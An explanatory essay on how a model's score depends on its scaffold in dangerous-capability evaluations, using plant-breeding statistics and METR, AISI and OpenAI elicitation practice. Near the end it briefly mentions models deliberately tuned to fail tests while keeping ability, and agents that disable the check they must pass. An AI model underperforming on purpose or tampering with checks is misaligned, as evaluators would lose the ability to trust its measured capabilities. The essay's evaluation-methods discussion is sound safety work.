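# Model-by-scaffold interaction and the conditions for dangerous capability evaluation

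## Why one model gets different scores from different software

A large language model takes in text and produces text. To repair a program or look something up on the web, it needs other software to give it the task, run the commands it writes, show it the results and call it again. That software is the scaffold, which supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory, and the loop in which the model acts. Many engineers call it a "harness" instead. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding systems, treats the two words as near-synonyms and describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

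An agent's test score therefore reflects the model and its scaffold together. People mostly read it as a fact about the model, and AI developers and governments use such scores to judge whether a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Yet changing the scaffold can change the score substantially, and the same change can raise one model's score and lower another's.

### One question in two scaffolds

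In *ReAct*, short for "reasoning and acting", Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) described the simple loop that most current agents build on. They gave PaLM-540B, a Google model, three commands for using Wikipedia: "search" returns the first five sentences of an article, "lookup" finds the next sentence on the page containing a given phrase, and "finish" submits an answer.

Their prompt included worked examples for the model to imitate. In one, the question is whom Matt Groening named the *Simpsons* character Milhouse after. The example opens with a "thought", a line of reasoning that changes nothing outside the text. This first thought is that a search for Milhouse should be enough. The search command follows, and the scaffold runs it and pastes in the top of the article, which covers the character's full name and voice actor but not where the name came from. The second thought is that the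 paragraph lacks the answer, so the phrase "named after" is worth trying. A lookup command follows, and the scaffold returns one sentence that points to President Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous. The example ends with a third thought containing the conclusion and a finish command that submits it.

In this loop, the model only produces text, and the scaffold does the fetching, pasting and stopping. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of medical agents, formally defines a harness as three procedures. The first builds the text the model sees at each turn, the second executes the model's action and updates the record, and the third ends the run.

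The loop helps on some tasks but not others. On a fact-checking test, PaLM-540B scored 60.9% with ReAct and 56.3% when it reasoned step by step without looking anything up. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several articles, it scored lower with ReAct, at 27.4% against 29.4%. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures and found that the model often got stuck repeating the same thought and command.

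Other scaffolds add planning and selection. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, built Triframe, which runs three stages before every action. A separate call to the model, the "advisor", writes a strategy. Several "actor" calls then propose actions in parallel, and several "rater" calls compare the proposals. The scaffold executes only the highest-rated proposal.

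Suppose the Milhouse question went through Triframe. The advisor might suggest checking a source before answering. One actor might then propose searching for Milhouse, another might propose searching for Groening, and a third might propose answering from memory. The raters score all three proposals, the scaffold runs the one with the highest score, and the cycle repeats with the result available to the model. With one advisor, three actors and two raters, each step takes six calls to the model, so the three steps of the simple loop would take eighteen calls instead of three.

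Whether that is worth the extra calls depends on the model. A model can gain a lot if its first few proposals tend to include a good one, though seldom the first, and it can recognise which one is good. If its first proposal is usually right, the extra calls are mostly wasted, and a model that rates proposals badly may discard its best one. In an early experiment of this kind, METR (2024) had GPT-4 generate eight candidate actions at every step and ran the one that a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, scored highest. Together with better tools and prompts, this raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, a difference too small to be statistically significant on 195 tasks.

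Scaffolds with similar descriptions can also differ in what they do. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) first labelled one of his designs "triframe-style", then renamed it Planner-Actor-Rater because its rater reviews progress on the task instead of choosing among competing actions. A single model's accuracy varied by as much as 28 percentage points across his three scaffolds.

### The parts that vary

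The most visible difference between scaffolds is the tools they give the model. Mini-SWE-agent, a research scaffold of about 100 lines of Python, provides only a command line, while Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding product, has 43 tools in the version that Barbaste and colleagues examined. Scaffolds also differ in how they handle context, which matters in long tasks because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Mini-SWE-agent keeps the whole history. Other scaffolds summarise the older part, which saves room but may drop a detail the model needs later.

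Prompts vary from a few lines to elaborate instructions about planning and to-do lists. Scaffolds also differ in how they handle failed commands, how many attempts they give the model, and whether they sample several answers and keep the best. Runs also differ in their token budget, the amount of text (counted in word fragments) that the model may read and write before the run ends. In a comparison of scaffolds, METR allowed Claude Opus 4.5 eight million tokens per task and GPT-5 sixteen million. When METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens inside Claude Code, the result barely changed.

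A more elaborate scaffold does not reliably produce a higher score. Mini-SWE-agent's reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, though the models and dates differ. In 2024, METR tried two off-the-shelf scaffolds, and both did noticeably worse than its own very plain one with the same model. This suggested to METR that small differences in prompting or scaffolding can easily hurt performance by accident.

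### Elicitation and tests for danger

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Its methods include scaffolds, prompts, tools, a larger computing budget and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also lists setups in which several copies of a model criticise one another.

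Poor elicitation causes failures that reveal little about the model. METR's (2024) guidelines for evaluators call these failures spurious, such as when a bug cuts off the end of the task instructions, a token limit stops the run too early, or the model submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. A small fix removes them. METR distinguished them from "real" failures that have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Deciding which kind of failure occurred takes judgement, and METR described its categories as reasoned guesses.

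The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score that better elicitation would give. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold. Some of that difference probably reflects tuning to the test, because the top scaffolds build in knowledge of the benchmark, with separate prompts for locating the bug and for writing test cases. However, 62.2% was only the best published result, and the scaffold that would get the most from the model may not exist yet. An evaluator can therefore measure the difference between two scaffolds but never the whole elicitation gap.

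An elicitation gap on a bug-fixing test makes a product look worse than it is. The gap matters more in a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that AI companies increasingly use these evaluations to show that a model is safe enough to release. A weak scaffold can produce what they call a false negative, in which the test misses a dangerous capability that the model has.

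*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple cybersecurity task in which evaluators give the model code with a security flaw. Exploiting the flaw exposes a hidden string of text, and the model passes if it submits the string. In biology, evaluators can ask a model to write a laboratory protocol or work out why an experiment failed, then compare its answers with specialists' answers. By 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models were beating PhD-level experts at both tasks.

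A result of this kind calls for action when it reaches a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such thresholds in most of the policies it surveyed, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes identifying them a core component. Gekker and colleagues propose that evaluators derive a threshold by first identifying the decision the test will inform, then who might do harm and how, then the capability those people lack, and finally the level at which that capability becomes dangerous. They add that experts who look at the results should agree on whether the model has passed a good threshold. Such agreement is hard to reach if the results change with the software.

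### Model, scaffold and interaction

How they change matters as much as how far. Wang and colleagues split each score into parts:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

The model effect is how far a model's average score across all scaffolds is above or below the overall average. The scaffold effect is the same difference for a scaffold's average across all models. The interaction is what remains of a score after subtracting the overall average and both effects. The table shows three invented cases for two models and two scaffolds. Scores are in per cent and leave out run-to-run variation.

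| Case | Scaffold | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | Simple loop | 50 | 40 | +10 |
| | Plan-and-rate | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| Interaction, same order | Simple loop | 47 | 43 | +4 |
| | Plan-and-rate | 63 | 47 | +16 |
| Crossover | Simple loop | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| | Plan-and-rate | 70 | 40 | +30 |

In all three cases, the averages are 55 for Model A, 45 for Model B, 45 for the simple loop, 55 for plan-and-rate, and 50 overall. Model A therefore has a model effect of +5 and plan-and-rate has a scaffold effect of +5. Adding both effects to the overall average gives a predicted score of 60 for the pair. The pair scores 60 in the first case, 63 in the second (an interaction of 3 points), and 70 in the third (an interaction of 10 points). The interaction in the third case is large enough to reverse the order of the models when the scaffold changes, which is called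 a crossover.

In a two-by-two table, A's lead in each scaffold equals its average lead (here 10 points) plus or minus twice the interaction. B therefore overtakes A in one scaffold once the interaction exceeds half the average lead. A slight interaction can reverse the order of two nearly equal models, but a much stronger model may stay ahead in both scaffolds even when the interaction is large.

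Real scores show the same pattern. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed public results on SWE-bench Verified and found that a scaffold from the software company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, but GPT-4o one of its worst, 26%. GPT-4o reached 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. This is a marked interaction, yet in the 15 cases where two models had both run in the same two scaffolds, the order of the models reversed only twice, each time with a small gap. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a scaffold that tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on a customer-service test without reversing their order. However, that comparison used 15 tasks with one attempt at each, so chance alone could produce differences about as large as those between the scaffolds. This is why Wang and colleagues repeat every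 run and report that variation separately.

Two models can also do best in different scaffolds without changing rank. Preliminary measurements by METR suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 does better in Triframe than in ReAct. This is an interaction, but it doesn't establish whether the models' ranking depends on the scaffold.

An interaction can lead evaluators to misjudge whether a model reaches a safety threshold even without a crossover, when the models rank the same in both scaffolds. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60, and evaluators test only in the simple loop because it is cheap. If there is no interaction, they can correct for the weaker scaffold by adding ten points to every model's score, and they correctly conclude that A reaches 60. In the second case, where there is an interaction, the same correction gives A 57, so they pass it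 as safe even though it scores 63 in the other scaffold.

### Which scaffold should count

If the verdict depends on the scaffold, someone has to decide which scaffold it refers to. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared scaffolds on a public leaderboard of AI agents and found that switching scaffolds helped some models and hurt others. They argue that an evaluator who wants to predict ordinary performance should fix the scaffold that people will actually use, while one who wants to find a model's maximum should run several and take the best result. A safety threshold doesn't quite fit either purpose, because it has to guard against what someone might do with the model after its release.

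There are four main answers to the question of which scaffolds should count when judging a model's capability. The first is to judge the model in its best-known condition, the scaffold that gives it its highest score among those tested. The second is to use a typical condition, which can mean either a standard scaffold shared by all models or the one in which most users run the model. The third is to set the threshold by the worst case, the strongest scaffold that a relevant misuse actor (a person or group who would use the model to cause harm) could plausibly obtain while the model is in use, whether or not anyone has tested it. The fourth is to report a scaffold profile, the model's scores across a stated set of scaffolds, and to match the conditions to the threat. Biologists similarly describe a plant variety by its reaction norm, the curve of a trait across environments, instead of by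 its yield in one field.

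## How plant breeders compare varieties whose ranking changes with the field

### Reaction norms

The reaction norm comes from experiments on the water flea *Daphnia*. Woltereck (1909), in *Weitere experimentelle Untersuchungen über Artveränderung* ("Further experimental studies of change in species"), raised local forms of *Daphnia* on measured amounts of algae and plotted head height against food for each form. *Daphnia* can reproduce without mating, so he could raise genetically uniform animals under different conditions.

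Three forms of one species gave three different curves of head height against diet. On poor food all three had low heads, and even a practised observer could barely tell them apart. On a middling diet the first form grew a tall "helmet" and the other two did not. On a rich diet the second form caught up with the first, while the third still grew very little. The height difference between the first two forms can't be given as a single figure, because it is large on a middling diet and close to zero on the other two. Woltereck named the full set of these curves the *Reaktionsnorm*, and argued that this set is what an animal inherits.

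Woltereck also worked out how much measurement a reaction norm takes. Head height also depends on temperature and on how many generations have passed since the line hatched from a resting egg, so even a rough account of this one trait needed nine curves with three feeding levels each, or 27 cultures. He refused to treat a trait as known until someone had measured it on at least three diets, a standard that a model scored in a single scaffold falls well short of.

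According to Peirson in *Richard Woltereck's Concept of Reaktionsnorm*, biologists now often use "reaction norm" more narrowly, for one trait across the environments in a particular study. In 1985 Sara Via and Russell Lande also replaced the continuous curve with a list of separate values, one per environment. A scaffold profile is a list of this kind, which suits scaffolds because they have no natural order, unlike diets, which run from poor to rich.

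The whole list is worth keeping because, when an organism and its surroundings interact, a result can't be divided into a share due to each. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 paper, illustrates this with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting the bricks gives each man's share. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, counting can't separate their shares. An agent's score is like the second wall. The model writes the commands and the scaffold runs them, so no fraction of a solved task belongs to either. An investigator can still record which result goes with which combination, and Lewontin calls that table the norm of reaction. His example uses fruit fly larvae that other researchers had raised at three temperatures. A few genotypes survived badly at all three, but most of the lines on his graph cross,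 which means the genotypes' ranking changes with temperature.

### Trials at many sites

Breeders collect such tables in multi-environment trials, which grow the same varieties at many sites and often over several years. One barley trial in eastern Canada covered 33 varieties at 12 sites. Its results for 1983 are in agridat's *lin.superiority*, part of a public collection of farm-trial data. The standard model for the yield of one variety at one site has the same parts as Wang and colleagues' formula for an agent's score, with the variety in place of the model and the site in place of the scaffold:

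yield = overall mean + variety effect + site effect + interaction + error

The error is the variation between plots of the same variety at the same site. Breeders plant several such plots because with only one, they could not separate error from interaction.

The table below gives invented scores for three models, each run with four scaffolds. S1 is a standard loop that evaluators use for every model, S2 adds a planner, S3 is a popular commercial harness and S4 is a specialised security scaffold. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, assumed for now to have no measurement error.

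| Model | S1 shared loop | S2 planner | S3 commercial harness | S4 security scaffold | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 44 | 62 | 50 | 49 |
| B | 48 | 46 | 42 | 60 | 49 |
| C | 34 | 38 | 40 | 44 | 39 |
| Mean | 40.7 | 42.7 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 45.7 |

A and B both average 49, although B does better than A in three of the four scaffolds. A's average matches B's because of one very good result in the commercial harness.

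The overall mean is 45.7, so A has a model effect of +3.3 and S3 has a scaffold effect of +2.3. Adding both effects to the mean gives a predicted score of 51.3 for A in S3. A scored 62, so the interaction is 10.7. The same calculation for every cell gives the following interactions.

| Model | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4.0 | −2.0 | +10.7 | −4.7 |
| B | +4.0 | 0.0 | −9.3 | +5.3 |
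| C | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.3 | −0.7 |

Breeders compare the sizes of the three parts by squaring each effect and adding the squares over all the cells. Here the sums are 267 for the model effects, 215 for the scaffold effects and 293 for the interactions, which total 775. Interaction therefore accounts for 38% of the total, more than the models (34%) or the scaffolds (28%).

Those percentages hold only for these models in these scaffolds, so the calculation is what Lewontin calls a "local analysis". Without the commercial harness (S3), the interaction falls from 38% of the sum of squares to 5%. A and B are also no longer tied. B averages 51.3 and A 44.7, and the order is B, A, C in all three remaining scaffolds. An evaluator who never tried S3 would conclude, on seemingly good evidence, that the scaffold hardly matters to the ranking. Lewontin warned of this error, since a narrow range of environments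 usually shows much less interaction than the full range would.

He also pointed out that holding the environment constant does not always reduce variation. The twelve scores in the table have a variance of about 65 squared percentage points, but the variance among the three models in S3 alone is about 99. Standardising on one scaffold can thus exaggerate the differences between models as easily as hide them.

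### Measures of stability

A breeder comparing hundreds of varieties needs a few numbers for each one instead of a full list of yields. Finlay and Wilkinson (1963), in *The analysis of adaptation in a plant-breeding programme*, studied 277 barley varieties grown for several seasons at three sites in South Australia. They used the average yield of all the varieties at each site in each season as a measure of the growing conditions. They then fitted a straight line for each variety, relating its yield to that average.

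The slope of the line describes how the variety responds to better conditions. A variety with a slope of 1 gains as much as the average variety. One with a steeper slope does especially well in good conditions and loses more in poor ones, while one with a shallower slope varies less from place to place. A model's slope is the sum of its score in each scaffold times that scaffold's effect, divided by the sum of the squared scaffold effects. A's slope is 96 ÷ 71.6, or 1.34, B's is 0.84, and C's is 0.82.

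These slopes summarize the table poorly. They predict that in the security scaffold A will score about 57 and B about 54, but A scores 50 and B scores 60. They account for only 4% of the interaction. Slopes work when varieties differ mainly in how much they gain from generally better conditions, but A and B differ in which scaffold suits them.

The method is also somewhat circular, because each variety is compared with an average that includes it. This hardly matters with 277 varieties, but with three models, each supplies a third of the average. S3 looks like a good scaffold mostly because A scored 62 in it. B and C alone average 41 in S3, the same as they do in the shared loop.

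Wricke's ecovalence, from 1962, is the sum of a variety's squared interactions, so it measures how far the variety departs from what the two averages predict. It does not depend on fitting a straight line. A scores 156, B 132 and C only 6, which makes C by far the most stable, but C is also the worst model in every scaffold. A breeder who selected on ecovalence alone would therefore choose consistently mediocre varieties.

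The superiority measure that Lin and Binns published in 1988 avoids this by comparing each variety with the best one at every site:

superiority = sum of (best score at the site − variety's score)² ÷ (2 × number of sites)

Lower values are better. The best scores in the four scaffolds are 48, 46, 62 and 60. A falls short of them by 8, 2, 0 and 10 points. The squares of these shortfalls add up to 168, and dividing by 8 gives A a value of 21. B falls short only in S3, but by 20 points, so its value is 400 ÷ 8, or 50. C's value is 125. A ranks ahead of B despite leading in only one scaffold, because squaring gives one large shortfall more weight than several small ones.

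| Model | Mean | Lowest | Highest | Slope | Ecovalence | Lin–Binns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | 40 | 62 | 1.34 | 156 | 21 |
| B | 49 | 42 | 60 | 0.84 | 132 | 50 |
| C | 39 | 34 | 44 | 0.82 | 6 | 125 |

A and B tie on the mean, B is slightly better on ecovalence, and A is clearly better on the Lin–Binns measure. The choice of measure depends on which outcome the farmer most needs to avoid, and the same will be true for a regulator.

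### Groups of sites that share a winner

Breeders also want to know which varieties suit which sites. AMMI, short for "additive main effects and multiplicative interaction", begins by subtracting the variety and site averages, as in the table of interactions above. It then gives each variety and each site a number, chosen so that their products match the interactions as closely as possible. If one pair leaves too much unexplained, AMMI adds a second pair, and so on.

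On the invented table, A gets +0.74, B −0.67 and C −0.06. The commercial harness gets +14.2, the security scaffold −7.0, the shared loop −5.6 and the planner −1.6. Multiplying A's number by the harness's gives 10.5, close to the actual interaction of 10.7. In this pattern, A suits the commercial harness, B suits the security scaffold and the shared loop, and C has no marked preference. The pattern captures 97% of the interaction, compared with 4% for the slopes. A high figure is easier to reach here than in a real trial, because three models allow at most two patterns.

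Researchers can look for the cause of a pattern like this. In wheat, they have traced interactions to how early-maturing varieties respond to cold and how tall varieties respond to drought. For model A, they might ask whether its developer trained it on the commands that the commercial harness uses.

GGE analysis (for "genotype plus genotype-by-environment") subtracts only the site averages, so the variety effect and the interaction stay together. A good site improves the results of every variety, so the site effect doesn't help breeders decide what to plant there. Supporters of GGE and AMMI openly disagreed about whether to combine the variety effect and the interaction or keep them separate when *GGE biplot vs. AMMI analysis of genotype-by-environment data* (2007) reviewed the two methods. The review compares the methods for evaluating varieties, evaluating test sites and sorting sites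 into mega-environments.

A mega-environment is a group of sites where the same variety performs best. CIMMYT, the international maize and wheat research centre, instead defines it as a broad area with similar conditions, which need not be contiguous and often spans continents (quoted in Luquez, 2010, *Megaenvironments for grain yield in soybean in Argentina*). Luquez treats finding these groups as a prerequisite for recommending any variety, since a single recommendation for two groups with different best varieties will be wrong in one of them. In Ontario, for example, trial results pointed to two mega-environments for winter wheat.

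The invented table also has two groups. A wins in S3, and B wins in S1, S2 and S4, where it averages 51.3 against A's 44.7. They tie at 49 only when averaged over both groups. B leads by only two points in S2, however, so a repeat of the trial could easily move S2 into A's group.

### Testing whether a crossover is real

Changing the scale of measurement can make some interactions disappear. If a new scaffold raises one model's score from 10% to 20% and another's from 20% to 40%, the gains differ in percentage points, but both scores double, so the interaction disappears on a log scale. A crossover, where the models' ranking changes between scaffolds, remains under any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher, because the order of the models within each scaffold stays the same. A crossover in the scores may still be due to chance in which tasks the models solved, and breeders borrowed a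 test for this from medicine.

In 1985 Gail and Simon proposed a test for whether a treatment is better than its rival for some groups of patients and worse for others. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* applies the test to differences between two proportions, and A's lead over B is such a difference. The following calculation uses scaffolds in place of groups of patients.

1. Take A's lead over B in each scaffold: −8, −2, +20 and −10 points.
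2. Divide each lead by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, and square the result. With 200 separate tasks per cell and success rates near one half, the standard error is about 5 points. The squares are 2.56, 0.16, 16 and 4.
3. Add up the squares for the scaffolds where B leads, which gives 6.72, and for those where A leads, which gives 16.
4. Compare the smaller sum with a critical value. For four groups and a 5% risk of a false alarm, it is about 5.43.

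The smaller sum exceeds 5.43, so the evidence supports a real lead in both directions. The formula in *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon* (Held, 2024) gives a p-value of about 0.03.

With 50 tasks per cell, the standard error doubles to 10 points and the sums fall to a quarter of their size. The smaller sum is 1.68, below the 5.43 needed to pass, and the p-value is about 0.32. With the same percentages, passing would take roughly 162 tasks per cell, or about 1,300 runs for two models in four scaffolds.

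If the Gail–Simon test doesn't detect a crossover, that is only weak evidence that there is none. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, considered a medical trial at ten centres, large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the treatment's average benefit. If the treatment did harm at two of the centres, the test would detect the crossover at most 35% of the time. In one of their simulations, an ordinary test for interaction succeeded in 77% of trials and the Gail–Simon test in 4%. They feared that researchers would detect an interaction, fail to detect a crossover, and wrongly conclude that the interaction was unimportant.

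As an alternative, they proposed dividing the standard deviation of the lead by its average, and suggested 0.5 as a possible cut-off for an interaction worth worrying about. A leads C by 6, 6, 22 and 6 points. The average is 10 and the standard deviation 8, so the ratio is 0.8. The two models never change places, yet "A is ten points better than C" is a bad description of all four scaffolds. (To allow for chance, Boos and colleagues would require the lower confidence limit of the ratio to exceed the cut-off.)

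The Gail–Simon test assumes that the estimates for different groups are independent, which is reasonable when the groups are different patients at different hospitals. But evaluators usually run the same tasks in every scaffold, and a task that is unusually hard for model A in one scaffold may also be hard for it in the others, so the estimates may not be independent. Evaluators would do better to compare the models task by task and estimate the error by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's results from all scaffolds together.

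Whether a crossover is statistically significant can also depend on the outcome measured. Boos and colleagues re-examined an example from Gail and Simon that compared two treatments in four groups of patients. The crossover was significant when the outcome was the relative rate at which the disease returned, but not when it was the proportion of patients free of disease after three years. Evaluators could have the same problem if they measured the share of tasks solved in one analysis and the time to a solution in another.

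### Ranking models and crossing a threshold

Plant breeders mostly need to choose between varieties. Evaluators applying a capability threshold instead need to determine whether one model reaches a fixed level, which doesn't require comparing it with other models.

If the interactions in the invented table were all zero, A and B would both score 44, 46, 51.3 and 54.7 in the four scaffolds, and C would score ten points lower in each. The ranking would be the same in every scaffold. With a threshold of 50, however, A and B would fall below it in the shared loop and the planner, and above it in the commercial harness and the security scaffold. A scaffold effect that all models share therefore does not change their ranking, but it can change whether a model crosses the threshold.

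The breeders' measures do not capture this. Adding 30 points to every score in the original table leaves the slopes, ecovalences and Lin–Binns values unchanged. It also leaves the leads used in the Gail–Simon test unchanged, although the standard errors change slightly. But it raises the share of tasks that B solves in the security scaffold from 60% to 90%. GGE analysis deliberately removes the site effect, which is sensible when choosing seed but a serious omission when checking a threshold. An evaluator who borrows these methods needs to keep the scaffold effect in the analysis.

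A change in ranking may also not affect the safety verdict. With a threshold of 70, A and B would swap places from scaffold to scaffold without either reaching it, though the crossover would still matter to a customer choosing between them. With a threshold between 40 and 62, the verdict on A would depend on which scaffold is used.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Breeders worry about crop failure, so they look hardest at a variety's lowest yield. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities worry about the highest score, so they have to interpret the stability measures the opposite way. A breeder looking at model A would be concerned about its 40 in the shared loop, while an evaluator would be concerned about its 62 in the commercial harness.

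A slope well above 1 is a drawback in a variety meant for poor land. In a dangerous capability evaluation, it is a warning that the model will look weak in a basic scaffold and gain more than others from a good one. Model A, for example, scores eight points below B in the shared loop but has the highest score in the table.

Ecovalence needs more care, because squaring hides whether a score was above or below what the averages predict. Most of A's 156 comes from its jump in S3 and most of B's 132 from its drop in the same scaffold, but only the jump is dangerous. A low ecovalence is good for both breeders and evaluators, since it suggests that a model's score in a new scaffold will be close to what the averages predict. On the Lin–Binns measure, breeders prefer the lowest value, but for evaluators it marks the most worrying model, the one that stays closest to the most capable model available,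 whatever scaffold a misuse actor has.

A deeper difference lies in where the environments come from. Fehr (2024), in *Principles of Cultivar Development*, separates predictable factors, such as soil type, row spacing and planting date, from unpredictable ones, which make a variety's relative performance shift between locations and years. Nobody chooses next year's weather. Breeders can treat the seasons in a trial as a sample of seasons to come, and averaging over more of them gives a better forecast. (Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, applies similar reasoning to test scores.)

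Scaffolds are more like row spacing, because people choose them. A list of four scaffolds doesn't represent any natural population, so an average over the list depends on which scaffolds the evaluators included. If they added a second commercial harness that behaved just like S3, A's mean would rise to 51.6 and B's would fall to 47.6. The tie would become a four-point lead for A, although neither model had changed. Running each cell more often would not remove this dependence on the list.

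Developers may also build a scaffold and a model for each other, by tuning the harness to the model or training the model inside the harness. A's interaction of 10.7 in S3 might be the intended result of such work. Lewontin recognised a milder version of this problem in nature, where genotypes are not always spread evenly over environments. A heat-sensitive animal may seek out cooler places, for example, and this matching affects the variation that an investigator observes. AI users similarly move to the scaffold that works best with their model, and a misuse actor has the same incentive. If no available scaffold is good enough, a capable actor can write another after the evaluation.

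AI evaluators can replicate their subjects more easily than biologists can. Lewontin noted that nobody can raise the same human genotype in several environments, and that doing so even with plants and animals takes cloning or inbreeding. A developer can run identical copies of a model in many scaffolds, on the same tasks and in the same week. The obstacle to testing every model in every scaffold is cost, but testing a few scaffolds often costs little compared with several seasons of field trials.

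It is unclear whether any dangerous capability evaluation has used the breeders' methods. Wang and colleagues use the additive model with its interaction term for medical agents, and Bulut looked for reversals between shared scaffolds on a test of software bugs. A dangerous capability evaluation could apply the same statistics if it ran every model in every scaffold, repeated the runs and kept the result of each task. It could also include a check, which in plant breeding is an established variety that serves as a standard for new ones. Four of the 33 entries in the Canadian barley trial were checks. An older, well-studied model could be the check in each new scaffold, although it would show only how the scaffold suits that model and might miss a jump like A's.

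## The case for judging a model at its best known score

In the invented trial of three models in four scaffolds, Model A solved 49% of the tasks on average but 62% in the commercial harness. Model B also averaged 49% but reached 60% in the security scaffold. Judging each model at its best known score means comparing the 62% and the 60% with a safety threshold. If the threshold is 60%, both models need stronger safeguards, even though each scored below that in the other three scaffolds.

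Developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs more safeguards. They add those safeguards because of what people could do with the model, and someone who wants to do harm needs only one method that works.

### Why a success outweighs a failure

Suppose a model breaks into a test server in one scaffold and fails in nine others. The success proves that the model can do it with that scaffold's tools and loop. The nine failures don't reduce the risk from an attacker who can use the scaffold that worked. Even if all ten attempts had failed, the evaluator could not rule out that the model would succeed in a different scaffold.

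Scores over many tasks follow the same logic:

score in any tested scaffold ≤ best known score ≤ score in the best possible scaffold

Each score sets a minimum for what the model could do with ideal elicitation, and the highest minimum makes the others redundant. Once an evaluator knows that A can solve 62% of the tasks, its 40% in the shared loop adds nothing about how dangerous it could be. (Chance tends to inflate the highest of several noisy scores, so the inequality holds for true success rates and only roughly for measured ones.)

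An average is also easier to manipulate than a best score. If A scored 20% in a fifth scaffold, its average would fall from 49% to about 43%, but its best score would still be 62%. A developer who wanted a lower best score would have to omit the result from the commercial harness or never test A in it.

In its 2024 guidelines, METR told evaluators who have several versions of a model or scaffold to use the highest-performing one, either by running them all or by running a few and justifying the selection. METR gave three reasons for measuring a model after some enhancement. First, someone might steal or modify the model. Second, even if nobody can, many users of a widely released model will try many approaches, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tools might achieve. Third, a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the specific tasks in the test while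 keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder.

This argument assumes that the success is genuine. A model may have memorised the solution, and METR suggests checking for long verbatim quotation, or for a working program written in one go on a task that normally takes rounds of debugging. A model may also find the answer online or disable the check it is supposed to pass. METR would also be suspicious of six runs scoring 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point task, since they might reflect a lucky guess or an agent that sometimes crashes. Evaluators should therefore use the highest *valid* score, and inspect surprising successes as closely as surprising failures.

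### How AISI looks for the best score

AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments is a checklist for finding a high score without being misled by it. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Its Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising the practice across the institute. An evaluator would work through the main items in roughly this order:

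1. Establish a baseline. Without the model's score in an ordinary setup, nobody can tell how much the elicitation added.
2. Choose the type of analysis. Asking whether a planner helps calls for a different comparison from asking how high the model can score.
3. Run a pilot study. A few runs may expose a broken tool before the evaluator has paid for hundreds.
4. Keep information about the test out of the tuning. AISI calls for care over this "data leakage", and over differences between the tasks used for tuning and those used for the final test.
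5. Build the strongest setup. The evaluator fixes egregious failures, makes sure the model has suitable tools and uses them properly, and exhausts the prompting techniques that might help, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning.
6. Report the result in a standard format, whether or not the technique worked. Sharing negative results inside AISI saves colleagues from repeating them.

The fourth item matters most for a best score. An evaluator who tries thirty prompts on the same fifty tasks will tend to pick the prompt that happens to suit those fifty. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tuning and reporting on the same data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, refers to AISI's protocol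 for the remedy, which is to divide the tasks into three separate sets. Evaluators explore by hand on two to five tasks, tune on 70–80% of the total, and do not look at the remaining 20–30% until they have finished tuning. The guidance does not formally cover agents but notes that many of its practices apply to them.

On a test of 100 tasks, the three sets might contain 3, 72 and 25. A final score of 62% on 25 tasks has a standard error of almost 10 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 81%. That range is too wide to show whether the model passes a threshold of 60%. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, however, and a large collection doesn't need to use most of its tasks for tuning. METR uses the opposite proportions, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff choose and adjust a scaffold on a small development set,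 then run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, for about 1,000 runs in all.

AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and treats the more intuitive parts of its checklist as evolving norms. Two careful evaluators could follow every item and still get different best scores.

### What OpenAI and Google have committed to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) comes close to requiring tests under the best known conditions. It commits the company to tests that approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract from a model. Evaluators are to use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that define it), the tests should include fine-tuning, because outsiders could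 then fine-tune it too.

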